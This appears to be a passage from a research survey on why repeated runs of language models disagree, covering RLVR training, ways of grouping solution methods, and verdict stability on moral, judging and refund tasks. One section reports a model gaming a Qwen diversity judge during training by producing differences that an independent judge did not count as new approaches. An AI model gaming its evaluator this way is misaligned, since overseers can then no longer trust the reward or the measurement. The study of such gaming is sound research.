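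Training on some problems can remove the rare correct runs on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested this on 3,000 problems and found that models trained with ordinary GRPO stopped solving some that the base model could occasionally solve. A method that kept the model close to its original probabilities on such problems preserved the rare solutions. This also preserves disagreement between runs, because most runs still give other answers.

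When training improves a model's accuracy on a hard problem, disagreement between runs can increase. Suppose a base model gives one wrong answer in 95 per cent of runs and the correct answer in 5 per cent, a disagreement rate of 0.095. The ideal update with β at 0.5 raises the correct share to 28 per cent and the disagreement rate to 0.40. The same can happen when a larger model makes partial progress on a hard question.

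Improvement on the training problems also carries over only partly to new ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 per cent after epoch 5, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed around 72 per cent.

### Agreement that training produces

Training can raise agreement without making answers more accurate. Label-free RLVR has no answer key, so the training software rewards the most common answer in the group. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in 50 per cent of runs, the correct one in 30 per cent and another wrong one in 20 per cent. If training rewards the first answer and β is 0.5, that answer's share rises to 88 per cent and the correct answer's share falls to 7 per cent. The disagreement rate drops from 0.62 to 0.22. The trained model's answers agree more often than in the earlier example, where training rewarded the correct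 answer.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) confirms that this kind of training helps when the initial majority is right and hurts when it is wrong. In its mathematical model, training on one problem also shifts the answers to others. As the number of problems grows, each problem's own answer settles more slowly, but the shared shift continues at the same rate. Adding training problems can therefore make collapse more likely, although a different kind of link between problems can protect against it.

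A related method rewards a model according to its own confidence. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that this training rewards confident mistakes too much, which makes the model more confident in them. Combining rewards from several models reduced the problem.

Agreement between runs can grow even while their reasoning stays varied. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that majority rewards encourage a model to change only its final answer, because the KL penalty adds up over every changed token and the answer has few tokens. This assumes that changing the answer adds little to the penalty. But by the time a model writes its answer, the reasoning often supports it so strongly that any other answer is extremely improbable, as Bahuguna found with Qwen2.5-7B. Overriding just one such token can add more to the penalty than changing a choice between equally likely tokens earlier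 in the trace. If a model did change only its answers, its runs would agree on a conclusion that their reasoning did not support.

A reliable answer key does not reward common mistakes, so agreement between runs on problems similar to the training set can be a useful sign of accuracy. But agreement is a poor measure of conviction, because it depends on how strongly training pushed the model. In the first worked example, the base model gives the correct answer in 40 per cent of runs. The ideal share after training is 64 per cent with β at 1, 83 per cent with β at 0.5 and 97 per cent with β at 0.25. The base model and the answer key are the same in all three cases, so the higher agreement comes from the weaker penalty, not from better evidence.

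## Telling different solution methods from noise

Researchers can't tell from counts of final answers whether runs used different methods, so they have to compare the reasoning traces. They generate many traces for one question, convert each into a form they can compare, sort the traces into groups, and check that the groups correspond to real methods. Few studies also test whether a run's group predicts its final answer, which they must do to learn whether differences in method explain disagreement between runs.

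### How much a method explains

Take again the yes-or-no question that three quarters of runs solve by one method and the rest by another, with a slip reversing one answer in ten. Two hundred runs would divide like this:

| Method | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Second | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| All runs | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The disagreement rate is 0.42 across all runs but only 0.18 among runs that use the same method. If w_m is the share of runs that use method m, D_m the disagreement rate among them and D the overall rate, the method explains this share of the variance in answers:

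$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{\sum_m w_m D_m}{D}.$$

Differences between methods account for 1 − 0.18/0.42, or 57 per cent, of the variation. The other 43 per cent is variation within methods, which could come from slips or from differences too fine for the grouping to capture.

Mutual information expresses the same idea through entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. For a method M and an answer A,

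$$I(M;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid M).$$

In the example, the uncertainty about a run's answer is 0.88 bits. Knowing the method lowers it to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.41 bits, or 47 per cent of the original uncertainty.

Both measures are misleadingly high when there are many small groups. If every trace formed its own group, the groups would predict every answer perfectly and reveal nothing. K groups unrelated to the answers of n runs still explain (K − 1)/(n − 1) of the variance on average. That is 0.5 per cent for two groups and 200 runs, but 29 per cent for ten groups and 32 runs. Researchers can find this baseline by shuffling the group labels among the runs.

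They also need to hide the final answers while grouping the traces. Otherwise they may group the traces by answer, and the groups will then predict the answers automatically.

### What counts as a different approach

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a solution's approach by the mathematical tools it uses, the way it sets up the problem, and the viewpoint it takes, such as coordinates or classical geometry. Two correct solutions count as using different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these.

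The researchers tested the definition on 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 competition-style problems. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees labelled the pairs, with two people per pair judging whether the solutions used the same approach or different ones. The two labels matched on 80 per cent of the pairs. Agreement was 91 per cent in algebra but only 67 per cent in geometry and in counting and probability. The researchers had chosen the pairs so that about half used the same approach. Two people guessing at random would therefore agree about half the time, so 67 per cent is modest agreement.

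Human labelling is too slow for thousands of traces, so Lee and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, as a judge to sort solutions into groups. The judge matched the human labels on 85 per cent of the pairs. On the 64 pairs where both people agreed, it differed from them only twice. It must therefore have matched the researchers' own ruling on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85 per cent overall, but made more errors on the clear pairs and fewer on the disputed ones. The judges are fairly reliable where the distinction is obvious, but the exact number of approaches they find depends on how different two solutions must be to count as separate approaches. In early trials, the judge often split one approach into several because of differences in notation or checking steps, so the researchers instructed it to merge doubtful cases.

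Another way to validate the groups is to compare them with methods that people have published. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a reference pool of 55 human strategies for 20 problems and repeats the models' runs to see whether new strategies keep appearing.

### Why word overlap and embeddings mislead

The way to compare two traces with the least compute is to count the short word sequences they share. Another way is to compare their embeddings, the vectors that a separate model produces to represent meaning. Macar and colleagues used embeddings to cluster the sentences in their job-candidate traces, but a whole solution contains much more text unrelated to its method.

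Lee and colleagues identify two reasons why these measures fail. One is that solutions to the same problem restate the same conditions, define similar variables and present the answer in the same format. In the human-labelled set, the typical word overlap among correct solutions to a problem was 61 per cent. On problems with more overlap, both word sequences and embeddings were much worse at detecting different approaches.

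The other reason is paraphrase. The researchers reworded solutions without changing the approach, for example by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. These small changes made two solutions with the same approach look less alike than two with different approaches. In one real case, two solutions both used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra. They scored as less similar than a pair that used different methods with similar notation.

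Simple measures can still detect large contrasts. Lee and colleagues repeatedly compared two sets of four solutions and checked whether each measure gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. The measures did well at distinguishing one approach from two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. A low score can therefore suggest that every run used the same approach, but a high score is little help in estimating how many approaches there are.

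Embeddings can also miss a contradiction. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) instead breaks each trace into an ordered list of claims and uses a language model trained on logical inference to check whether matching claims imply each other. It applies this method to runs that reach the most common answer, because runs with the same answer can contain contradictory explanations for it.

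### How training reduces the number of approaches

With a judge to sort solutions, researchers can check whether RLVR removes correct approaches or only makes the wording more uniform. Lee and colleagues count the approaches that appear, on average, among 16 correct solutions to one problem. If a model has written M correct solutions and n_i of them use approach i, the expected number is

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_i\left[1-\frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right].$$

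Each term is the chance that a random selection of 16 includes that approach. If 60 of 64 correct solutions use algebra and 4 use geometry, the selection always includes algebra and includes geometry 69 per cent of the time, so coverage is 1.69. An even split would give almost exactly 2.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO for 100 steps. On problems with at least three workable approaches, coverage fell from 2.30 to 1.79 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a separate olympiad test rose from 15 to 28 per cent for the smaller model and from 19 to 37 per cent for the larger one.

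The result for the smaller model is well supported. Coverage averaged 1.71 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Coverage also fell, from 2.13 to 1.79, when Claude was the judge. After 200 training steps, coverage was down to 1.45. The smaller fall in the 7-billion-parameter model is less certain because it comes from one training run. Both are base models limited to about 4,000 tokens per solution, so the figures may not apply to models that reason at length.

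Three training methods designed to preserve variety failed to prevent this loss. One rewarded differences in embeddings, another differences in wording, and the third differences in equations. With these methods, coverage in the 7-billion-parameter model ended between 1.51 and 1.57, lower than with plain GRPO. With the wording reward, 81 per cent of the later gain in textual variety came from solutions that used the same approach but looked less alike.

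Lee and colleagues then tried to reward different approaches directly. During training, a Qwen judge sorted each group's correct runs by approach, and every correct run earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n was the number of correct runs that used the same approach. This favored an even spread across approaches. Eight correct runs would earn a total bonus of 2.83 if they all used one approach, but 4 if they were split evenly between two.

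Coverage still fell, from 1.79 with plain GRPO to between 1.43 and 1.50 with three versions of the bonus, as measured by GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training. The Qwen judge gave the bonus-trained models higher figures, between 1.66 and 1.79, although it had given the untrained model and plain GRPO lower figures than GPT-5.2 had. This reversal suggests that the model learned to produce differences that the Qwen judge counted as new approaches but GPT-5.2 did not, so a judge that works well for measurement can become unreliable once a model trains against it.

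Other training methods have produced more variety than GRPO. *FlowBalance* (Huang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chance of two correct solutions to an AIME 2024 problem using different strategies was 22 per cent with its method and 10 per cent with GRPO, although this came from a single training run. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the successful strategies that several trained models found. Its method recovered 62 per cent of them in 32 samples per problem, about 11 percentage points more than GRPO. Both studies used judges to identify strategies, but neither rewarded the model for pleasing a judge, so the failure that Lee and colleagues found is less of a concern.

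### Two attempts without a judge

In some tasks, researchers can identify the method without a judge. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The answer is an expression, so it shows the method, and fixed rules can merge equivalent expressions such as 7 × 5 − 10 − 1 and 7 × 5 − (10 + 1). The researchers sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B for each of 204 puzzles with at least four kinds of solution.

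Researchers compared embeddings with the model's own hidden states, taking each from either the whole response or the final expression alone. They tested how often a representation placed two responses with the same kind of solution closer together than two with different kinds. Representations of the final expression did so 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 58 per cent for the whole response and 50 per cent by chance. Hidden states of the whole response also overlapped heavily across kinds of solution, so most of the improvement came from using only the final expression.

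Hidden states did have an advantage during the reasoning. At ten points along the trace, Fang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all responses that ended in the same kind of solution. These averages started close together and moved steadily apart, while the averaged embeddings overlapped for most of the trace. This suggests that hidden states carry information about the path a run is taking. But averages over many runs can separate clearly even when individual runs don't. The path and the answer are also almost the same thing in this game, so the result doesn't show that hidden states could identify the method behind a numerical answer.

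Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Cube*, found almost no separate groups when they clustered 2,000 of a small model's short explanations by the words they contained. They had trained the model for a different task, helping to solve SAT problems, which involve deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula. The model picks a variable, and a solver then tries the formula with that variable true and with it false.

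They judged the clusters by silhouette score. If a is an explanation's average distance from the others in its cluster and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). A score near 1 means the clusters are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The best average score was 0.088, and the clusters mostly reflected recurring vocabulary, such as "clause frequency".

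The low score does not show that the model's choices were noise. Each explanation was only one to three sentences long and often combined several reasons, so it may not have contained enough information for anyone to separate the strategies. When two experts sorted 50 of the explanations by main strategy, their agreement was only 0.37 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also mixed many formulas rather than comparing repeated runs of one question.

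The choices varied far more clearly than the explanations. Two runs of the final model on the same formula picked the same first variable only 18 per cent of the time. Erata and colleagues also examined 11 formulas that this model solved in some of its five runs but not in others. Only three of these formulas had a successful run and a failed run that started with the same variable. With so little agreement between runs, few matches would be expected even if the first choice had no effect on the outcome, so the low count does not show that the first choice decides whether a run succeeds.

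### Grouping runs that give different answers

Most studies group only correct solutions, which is the main gap in this research. Such grouping can show that several methods lead to the same answer, but not whether different answers come from different methods. The human labels that Lee and colleagues used to validate their judge also cover only correct solutions, and a method may be harder to recognise in a trace that goes wrong.

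Lee and colleagues found indirect evidence that the approach affects the answer. They gave models written plans for up to four approaches to each problem and generated many solutions from each plan. They compared sets of 16 solutions that followed one plan with sets spread over four. On average, the solutions in both kinds of set were equally likely to be correct. Yet using four plans instead of one raised the chance that a set contained at least one correct solution from 82 to 86 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, from 69 to 77 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B and from 84 to 89 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

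This gain would not occur if every plan for a problem had the same success rate. If two approaches each succeed half the time, four attempts include a correct one 94 per cent of the time, however they are divided between the two. Suppose instead that one approach succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Four attempts that all use one randomly chosen approach then include a correct one only 67 per cent of the time, while two attempts with each do so 99 per cent of the time. The approach therefore helps predict whether an answer is right. But the researchers assigned the plans, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement between ordinary runs comes from the approaches the model chooses for itself.

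Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, examined wrong runs directly. One competition problem asked for the sum of all radii at which a circle with a given centre touches a given parabola. Qwen3-8B attempted it 32 times. Every run used the same function for the squared distance and found the same two critical values, which correspond to radii of 9 and 41. The correct answer is their sum, 50. The three most common wrong answers came from different interpretations of these values:

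| Answer | Runs | What the runs did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | Kept only the smaller radius |
| 0 | 6 | Found one radius, allowed a negative one as well, and added the two |
| 41 | 4 | Kept only the larger radius, mistaking it for the minimum distance |

All of these runs would probably count as one approach under Lee and colleagues' definition, because they share the same tools, set-up and viewpoint, so approach would explain none of the disagreement. Yet the errors are systematic, since each one recurs and leads to a particular answer. Grouping the runs by how they interpreted the two values would predict their answers almost perfectly. Whether method seems to matter can therefore depend on how finely researchers divide it.

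To test the pattern more widely, Liu and colleagues used a Gemini model to judge whether pairs of wrong traces failed because of the same basic error. On 94 per cent of 127 problems, pairs with the same wrong answer shared an error more often than pairs with different wrong answers. Traces with the same wrong answer also had more similar wording, as measured by counting three-word sequences. Wrong answers therefore seem to be connected with particular mistakes, which is evidence against pure noise. However, the Gemini model appears to have read whole traces, including their final answers, and may have treated matching answers as a sign of matching errors. The comparison of different answers also used only one trace per answer, so it can't show how much of the variance the errors explain.

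Different mistakes can also lead to the same wrong answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write several faulty lines of reasoning that all led to one wrong answer a student had given. The model was simulating student errors, not repeatedly trying to solve a problem, but the examples show why researchers can't identify the method from the final answer alone.

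Embeddings do not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues compared 403 pairs of traces that gave different answers to the same AIME 2025 problem, and 76 per cent had an embedding similarity above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. On one problem, 27 of 32 runs were correct, and their traces were almost indistinguishable from two that gave isolated wrong answers. They conclude that embeddings miss real differences in reasoning. They may be right, but a single slip in a correct method would also produce a nearly identical trace and a different answer.

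Two other studies have grouped runs by strategy, including both correct and incorrect runs. Yeo and colleagues had one model summarise each run's final approach and another group the summaries without knowing which runs were correct. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, grouped all 64 attempts at each of a set of competition problems. Both studies used the groups to examine how many strategies a model tries and how many succeed. Comparing the groups with each run's final answer could also show how much of the disagreement between runs their strategies explain.

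### A test for rival answers

A direct test would use questions on which a model's completed runs split between at least two common answers. For each question, researchers would generate a hundred or more runs from one prompt and keep all of them, right or wrong. They would remove every statement of the final answer from each trace before a judge read it. The judge would label the method and the interpretation of the problem separately, because runs can share a method but interpret a result differently, as those on the circle problem do. People would need to check a sample of the labels on both wrong and correct traces.

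The researchers would then calculate the share of variance that each kind of label explains and compare it with the share that shuffled labels explain. With 100 runs and four groups, shuffled labels would explain only about 3 per cent. Traces in which a model tries several methods need careful labelling. Wu and colleagues found that runs given an outline sometimes switched to another strategy when the first one failed. A label based on the last method tried could then partly reflect whether the earlier ones had worked.

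Researchers could test whether the method influences the answer by resampling each trace from a point after the model chooses a method but before it reaches a result. If it does, prefixes with different methods should lead to different answers. Ikram and colleagues checked their simulated errors in a similar way, hiding the final answer and having a model continue the faulty reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the intended wrong answer 22 per cent of the time and corrected the mistake 70 per cent of the time. The continuations should therefore come from the model that wrote the trace, because a different model may correct an error that the original would repeat.

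## Repeated runs on ethical and judgment questions

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with an answer key. People also ask language models whether someone acted wrongly, whether a post is toxic or whether a customer deserves a refund, and informed people often disagree about the answers. Researchers can still count how often repeated runs agree on such questions, but the counts are harder to interpret.

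### What changes without an answer key

Researchers can measure the disagreement rate without an answer key, but they need one to measure bias (the distance from the average answer to the correct one) and error-incoherence. Without a key, they also have no simple way to tell whether a minority verdict was a slip.

Researchers could measure bias against the distribution of human answers, but whether a match is desirable depends on the use. Suppose 60 per cent of people call an action permissible and 40 per cent call it wrong. A model that says "permissible" in every run has a squared distance of 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32, from the human split, and a disagreement rate (the chance that two runs give different answers) of 0. A model whose runs split 60–40 has a distance of 0 and a disagreement rate of 0.48. The second model would be better at simulating an opinion survey but worse at deciding refunds,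 because two customers with identical claims would get different decisions almost half the time.

RLVR gives no direct reward for settling on a particular verdict on a contested moral question, because no automatic check exists for one. Training on human ratings or written principles can still favour particular verdicts, and the narrowing that RLVR causes on mathematics might carry over to moral questions. If direct reward were the main source of agreement between runs, moral verdicts should vary a lot.

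### Five models on 100 moral scenarios

Models' answers to moral questions varied little between repeated runs in a comparison from May 2026. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboo violations, and policy dilemmas such as pandemic triage. Each model answered every scenario three times with reasoning on and three times with it off or at its minimum. Each time, it gave one of two verdicts and chose the ethical framework behind it from six options, such as utilitarian or deontological (duty-based).

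Across three runs in the same setting, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the framework label on 4 to 22, depending on the model and setting. When one verdict differs from the other two, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so seven such scenarios give an average disagreement rate of 4.7 per cent between pairs of runs. For labels, all three runs can differ, so 22 varying scenarios give a rate between 15 and 22 per cent. Some of this difference is expected, because there are six possible labels and only two possible verdicts.

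Three runs are too few to show which scenarios can produce different verdicts. If 90 per cent of runs on a scenario give the same verdict, three runs will all agree 73 per cent of the time. Seven scenarios with varying verdicts could therefore come from about 26 scenarios with a 90–10 split.

The settings also limited how much the runs could vary. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen ran at a temperature of 0. Some models reasoned only briefly, with Claude averaging 33 tokens and GPT-5.5 averaging 84, compared with 2,639 for Qwen. A 33-token trace is about two sentences, which leaves little room for the reasoning to change direction. Madur describes the repeated samples as a check on noise in individual calls, not as a study of random sampling.

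When reasoning was turned on, the majority verdict changed on 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios and the majority label on 9 to 19 per cent. Some of these changes would also have occurred between two sets of three runs at the same setting, so reasoning did not cause all of them.

Many of the scenarios were also easy for the models. With reasoning off, all five gave the same majority verdict on 79 of them, and many are textbook cases that probably appeared in the training data. The other 21 included torture in a ticking-bomb case and editing human embryos. Since no model's verdict varied on more than seven scenarios, each model gave the same verdict all three times on at least 14 of these 21. A model can therefore give the same verdict every time on a question that other models answer differently, so its consistency does not show that the question is uncontested.

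### Judges that change their verdicts

Verdicts changed more often in *Jagged Judges* (August 2026), which tested nine models as judges. They decided whether responses were safe, whether statements were toxic, whether a text was AI-written, and whether answers to political questions were evasive. Each model gave a first verdict and then received the same request ten more times. On five-point scales, only a move of two or more points counted as a change.

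The researchers also put pressure on the judges, through expressions of doubt, counterarguments, false claims that experts or reviewers disagreed, and attempts at persuasion by another model. The last column below gives the average share of first verdicts that survived:

| Judge | Reasoning | Changed on identical repeats | Kept under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Off | 1.1% | 51% |
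| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Off | 2.1% | 51% |
| Grok-4.1 | Off | 3.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 3.7% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | Off | 4.6% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 5.3% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 6.1% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 6.4% | 70% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | On | 11.7% | 81% |

Because each repeat is compared with a first run, the third column is close to the rate at which two runs disagree. A rate of 11.7 per cent could mean that every item splits about 94–6 across runs, or that about a quarter of the items split evenly and the rest never change.

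The closest comparison of a model with and without reasoning is between the two versions of Grok-4.1. The reasoning version changed its verdict almost four times as often, as would be expected if different traces lead to different verdicts. However, the judges ran at a temperature of 0 only where the provider allowed it, so different temperatures could explain part of the gap. The two Gemini judges also reasoned, but they changed their verdicts no more often than GPT-5.2 did without reasoning.

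Models whose verdicts changed more on repeated runs mostly held them better under pressure. Grok-4.1 Reasoning was the least consistent on repeats and the hardest to argue out of its first verdict, while Claude Opus was the most consistent on repeats and gave up about half its verdicts under pressure. Variation between runs is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model will defend a verdict. The pattern across items was the opposite, as pressure tended to change more verdicts on items with less consistent repeats (average rank correlation of 0.42).

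These rates probably overstate variation in ordinary use, because the researchers selected borderline items for most of the tasks. Five of the six datasets also have reference labels, so an answer to most of the items can count as wrong even though the question calls for judgment. For example, whether a text is AI-written is a matter of fact.

### An ambiguous returns policy

The lowest agreement comes from a task with unclear rules. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) bases its customer-service cases on Amazon's returns policy, which requires most products to be in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase. In one case, a customer wants to return headphones after testing them for two hours. The model talks to a simulated customer and then chooses an outcome, such as a full refund, a partial refund, a denial or a referral to a human agent.

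Four models each responded to 98 scenarios three times. On average, two runs of the same model on the same scenario reached the same outcome 44.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 69.5 per cent for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, compared with 34.2 per cent for the reasoning model GPT-5 and 28.6 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, also a reasoning model. Two outcomes drawn at random in the proportions that the four models chose overall would match about 20 per cent of the time, so gpt-oss-120b was not far above chance.

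Some of this variation came from the simulated customer rather than the model being tested. GPT-4o mini played the customer and also sampled its words at random, so the conversation could differ between runs. A customer who mentions having opened the box may get a different decision from one who does not. Borkakoty and colleagues note that separating the two sources of variation would require replaying the same customer messages in every run.

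They had also chosen tasks on which outcomes varied. From 60 candidates, they kept all 35 on which a model had given at least two different outcomes in three runs, and only five of the other 25. Across all 60 tasks, pairs of runs agreed at most about 61 per cent of the time, which is the rate if each of the 35 had a two-to-one split. In these selection runs, the researchers asked the model directly for a resolution, so the simulated customer probably does not account for the variation in them.

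### Rerunning and rewording

Studies of moral judgment often measure how answers change when a question is reworded, but not when it is repeated. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured both. Four models judged 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, assigning the fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. None of the four was a reasoning model, and they gave the verdict before the explanation.

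Across three identical runs at a temperature of 0.4, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 3.9 per cent of conflicts and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4 per cent. The four models averaged 8.3 per cent. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view, or in the first person without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3 per cent.

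The researchers conclude that the effect of small edits is largely within the models' ordinary variation. But 8.3 per cent is the share of conflicts on which any of three identical runs differed, while 7.5 per cent is the share on which one new verdict differed from the majority of three. If a conflict has only two competing verdicts, with shares p and 1 − p, the chance that one more identical run differs from the majority is (1 + 4p(1 − p))/3 times the chance that three runs are not unanimous. This factor is between one third and two thirds, so identical reruns would have changed about 3 to 5.5 per cent of verdicts. Small edits therefore probably had some effect beyond ordinary variation. The effect of retelling the story is much too large to be ordinary variation.

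Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each model 15 times on a sample of 200 conflicts and found that a wider spread of verdicts between runs predicted more changes after rewording, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. For conflicts with a spread equivalent to a 65–35 split, the predicted chance of a change was 35 to 55 per cent, about twice that for conflicts with nearly unanimous runs. The correlation is more consistent with verdicts that are close to a tie, which either a new sample or a new wording can change, than with random errors, which would not by themselves make verdicts sensitive to wording.

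Four reasoning models were also tested, but only with changes to the prompt format, where 19.4 per cent of verdicts changed. Their traces show that when one model rechecked its conclusion on a conflict, the others did so on the same conflict 85.2 per cent of the time, so the conflict itself seems to determine much of the hesitation. Verdicts agreed across all three prompt formats in 37.9 per cent of cases where the model rechecked every time, and in 76.2 per cent of cases where it never did.

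### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A verdict can also stay the same while the reasons for it change. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four models judged whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions, which were either objective, such as a word limit, or subjective, such as an empathetic tone. Each model evaluated 320 documents 90 times at a temperature of 0, writing a justification before each yes-or-no verdict.

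Verdicts agreed more than 99 per cent of the time on both kinds of instruction. To measure the stability of the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each justification, grouped similar evidence using embeddings, and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. That share was only 19 per cent for a 200-word limit, because the judges gave different word counts in different runs. For subjective instructions, it ranged from 35 per cent (whether a statement was action-oriented) to 83 per cent (whether a headline was punchy).

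Some of this instability is harmless. A judge that counts 150 words in one run and 160 in the next has made a counting error, but both counts are within the limit. If one run cites "transform" as an action-oriented word and another cites "lead", both may be good evidence for the same verdict. The grouping was also so strict that it counted some rewordings as new reasons.

However, a judge that approves almost everything would produce the same pattern, and its agreement would not indicate how well it assesses documents. Shergadwala raises the possibility that judges invent a justification for a default yes. Comparing a judge's verdicts on documents that clearly pass and documents that clearly fail would show whether it responds to the text at all. Three of the four judges were not reasoning models, so models with longer reasoning traces might behave differently.

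A model's reasons can also shift within a single run. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) had three models reason about moral questions in four prescribed steps. A separate model then divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks for each step. The leading framework changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 per cent of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18 per cent of traces.

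The lead was usually small. An even split would give each framework 20 points, and the framework that most often led at a given step averaged only 24 to 29, so a minor difference in scoring could count as a switch. Still, the result suggests why framework labels varied more than verdicts in Madur's comparison. If a trace considers both consequences and duties, and both favour the same verdict, which single label it ends with may be nearly arbitrary.

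Ethical questions complicate the idea that disagreement between runs comes from distinct lines of reasoning. Two methods for solving a mathematics problem should give the same answer if the model carries them out correctly, but two ethical frameworks can support either the same verdict or opposite ones without any mistake. A researcher would need to test whether the framework a run relies on predicts its verdict, since a change of framework alone does not show that the verdict was likely to change.

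### Whether one norm governs the case

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tentatively suggest that answers are stable when the situation lets a model commit to a single governing norm, whatever that norm is.

The idea came from a study of choices under risk, published in November. Models chose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. The standard deviation of this estimate was at most 0.034 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. The larger standard deviation means Opus 5 was less stable, although the researchers describe it as the more stable model.

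A model that calculates the gamble's average payoff, 10 tokens, will give the same answer every time. Some cautious choices were also stable, so calculation cannot be the whole explanation. When a story stated that a low outcome would close a bridge or cause a bank to be seized, models avoided the risk regardless of wording, and the indifference point moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. When a low outcome meant only less revenue or fewer trips, rewording moved it by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that in the latter cases the model has to choose anew in each response whether to maximise the quantity or be careful.

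The explanation fits the returns cases, where the policy does not define "unused" and a model can favour either the customer or the company. If it is right, answers to these cases vary mainly because the model switches between recurring interpretations, and rarely because it slips. However, the evidence is thin. It comes from three stories of each kind and from reworded prompts, so it does not show how often runs on an identical prompt would disagree. The explanation also risks being circular unless researchers decide whether one norm governs a case before they see how stable the answers are.

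DRIP-R's materials could provide a fairer test. In a separate experiment, Borkakoty and colleagues added text that resolved the policy's ambiguities, and the models handled the cases better on average. Running the models many times on both versions of the policy, with fixed customer messages, would show whether the clearer policy also makes runs agree.

### The spread among people

A model's repeated answers to a question vary less than different people's answers to it. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models the tasks from 258 psychology experiments on commonsense reasoning, including moral judgment, with ten runs per question. The models' repeated answers were so concentrated that, to compare full distributions, the researchers instead asked each model to state how answers would be distributed.

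Repeated runs of a model are more like one person answering the same question several times than a group of people each answering it once. People in a group differ in upbringing, knowledge and values, while the runs share the same weights and prompt. Greater agreement among runs than among people therefore does not show that a model's views are more settled than a person's. The comparison with one person is also imperfect, because a person may remember an earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent.

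People also disagreed about the returns cases. On ten tasks, annotators marked every outcome they found plausible, without seeing any model's decision. Together they accepted an average of 4.1 outcomes per task, and they differed on at least one outcome in nine of the ten tasks. Their selections overlapped by an average of 46 per cent, which is not directly comparable with the models' 44.7 per cent agreement because annotators could select several outcomes and a model had to choose one.

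Some evidence suggests that models waver more on items that people disagree about. In one of the safety datasets in *Jagged Judges*, three people had labelled each item. A false claim that other reviewers disagreed changed 26.6 per cent of the models' binary verdicts on items where the three labels matched, and 37.0 per cent where they differed. This comparison measures changes under pressure. Repeated runs of the same prompt, without the false claim, would show whether the models' answers also vary more on the items that divided the labellers.

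## What averaging over runs shows and hides

A model whose answers to a question split 70–30 can look inconsistent or almost perfectly consistent, depending on whether researchers compare single runs or majority votes. Two single runs disagree 42 per cent of the time. Two majority votes, each over 25 new runs from the same answer distribution, disagree only about 3 per cent of the time.

### Three ways to combine runs

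Suppose seven of ten runs answer yes and three answer no. These shares estimate the answer distribution, which is how often a user can expect each answer. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't move the shares towards 100% and 0%.

A majority vote over the same runs returns yes and discards the three no's. The vote's consistency is the chance that another set of runs would produce the same majority answer. This chance can be high even when single runs often disagree.

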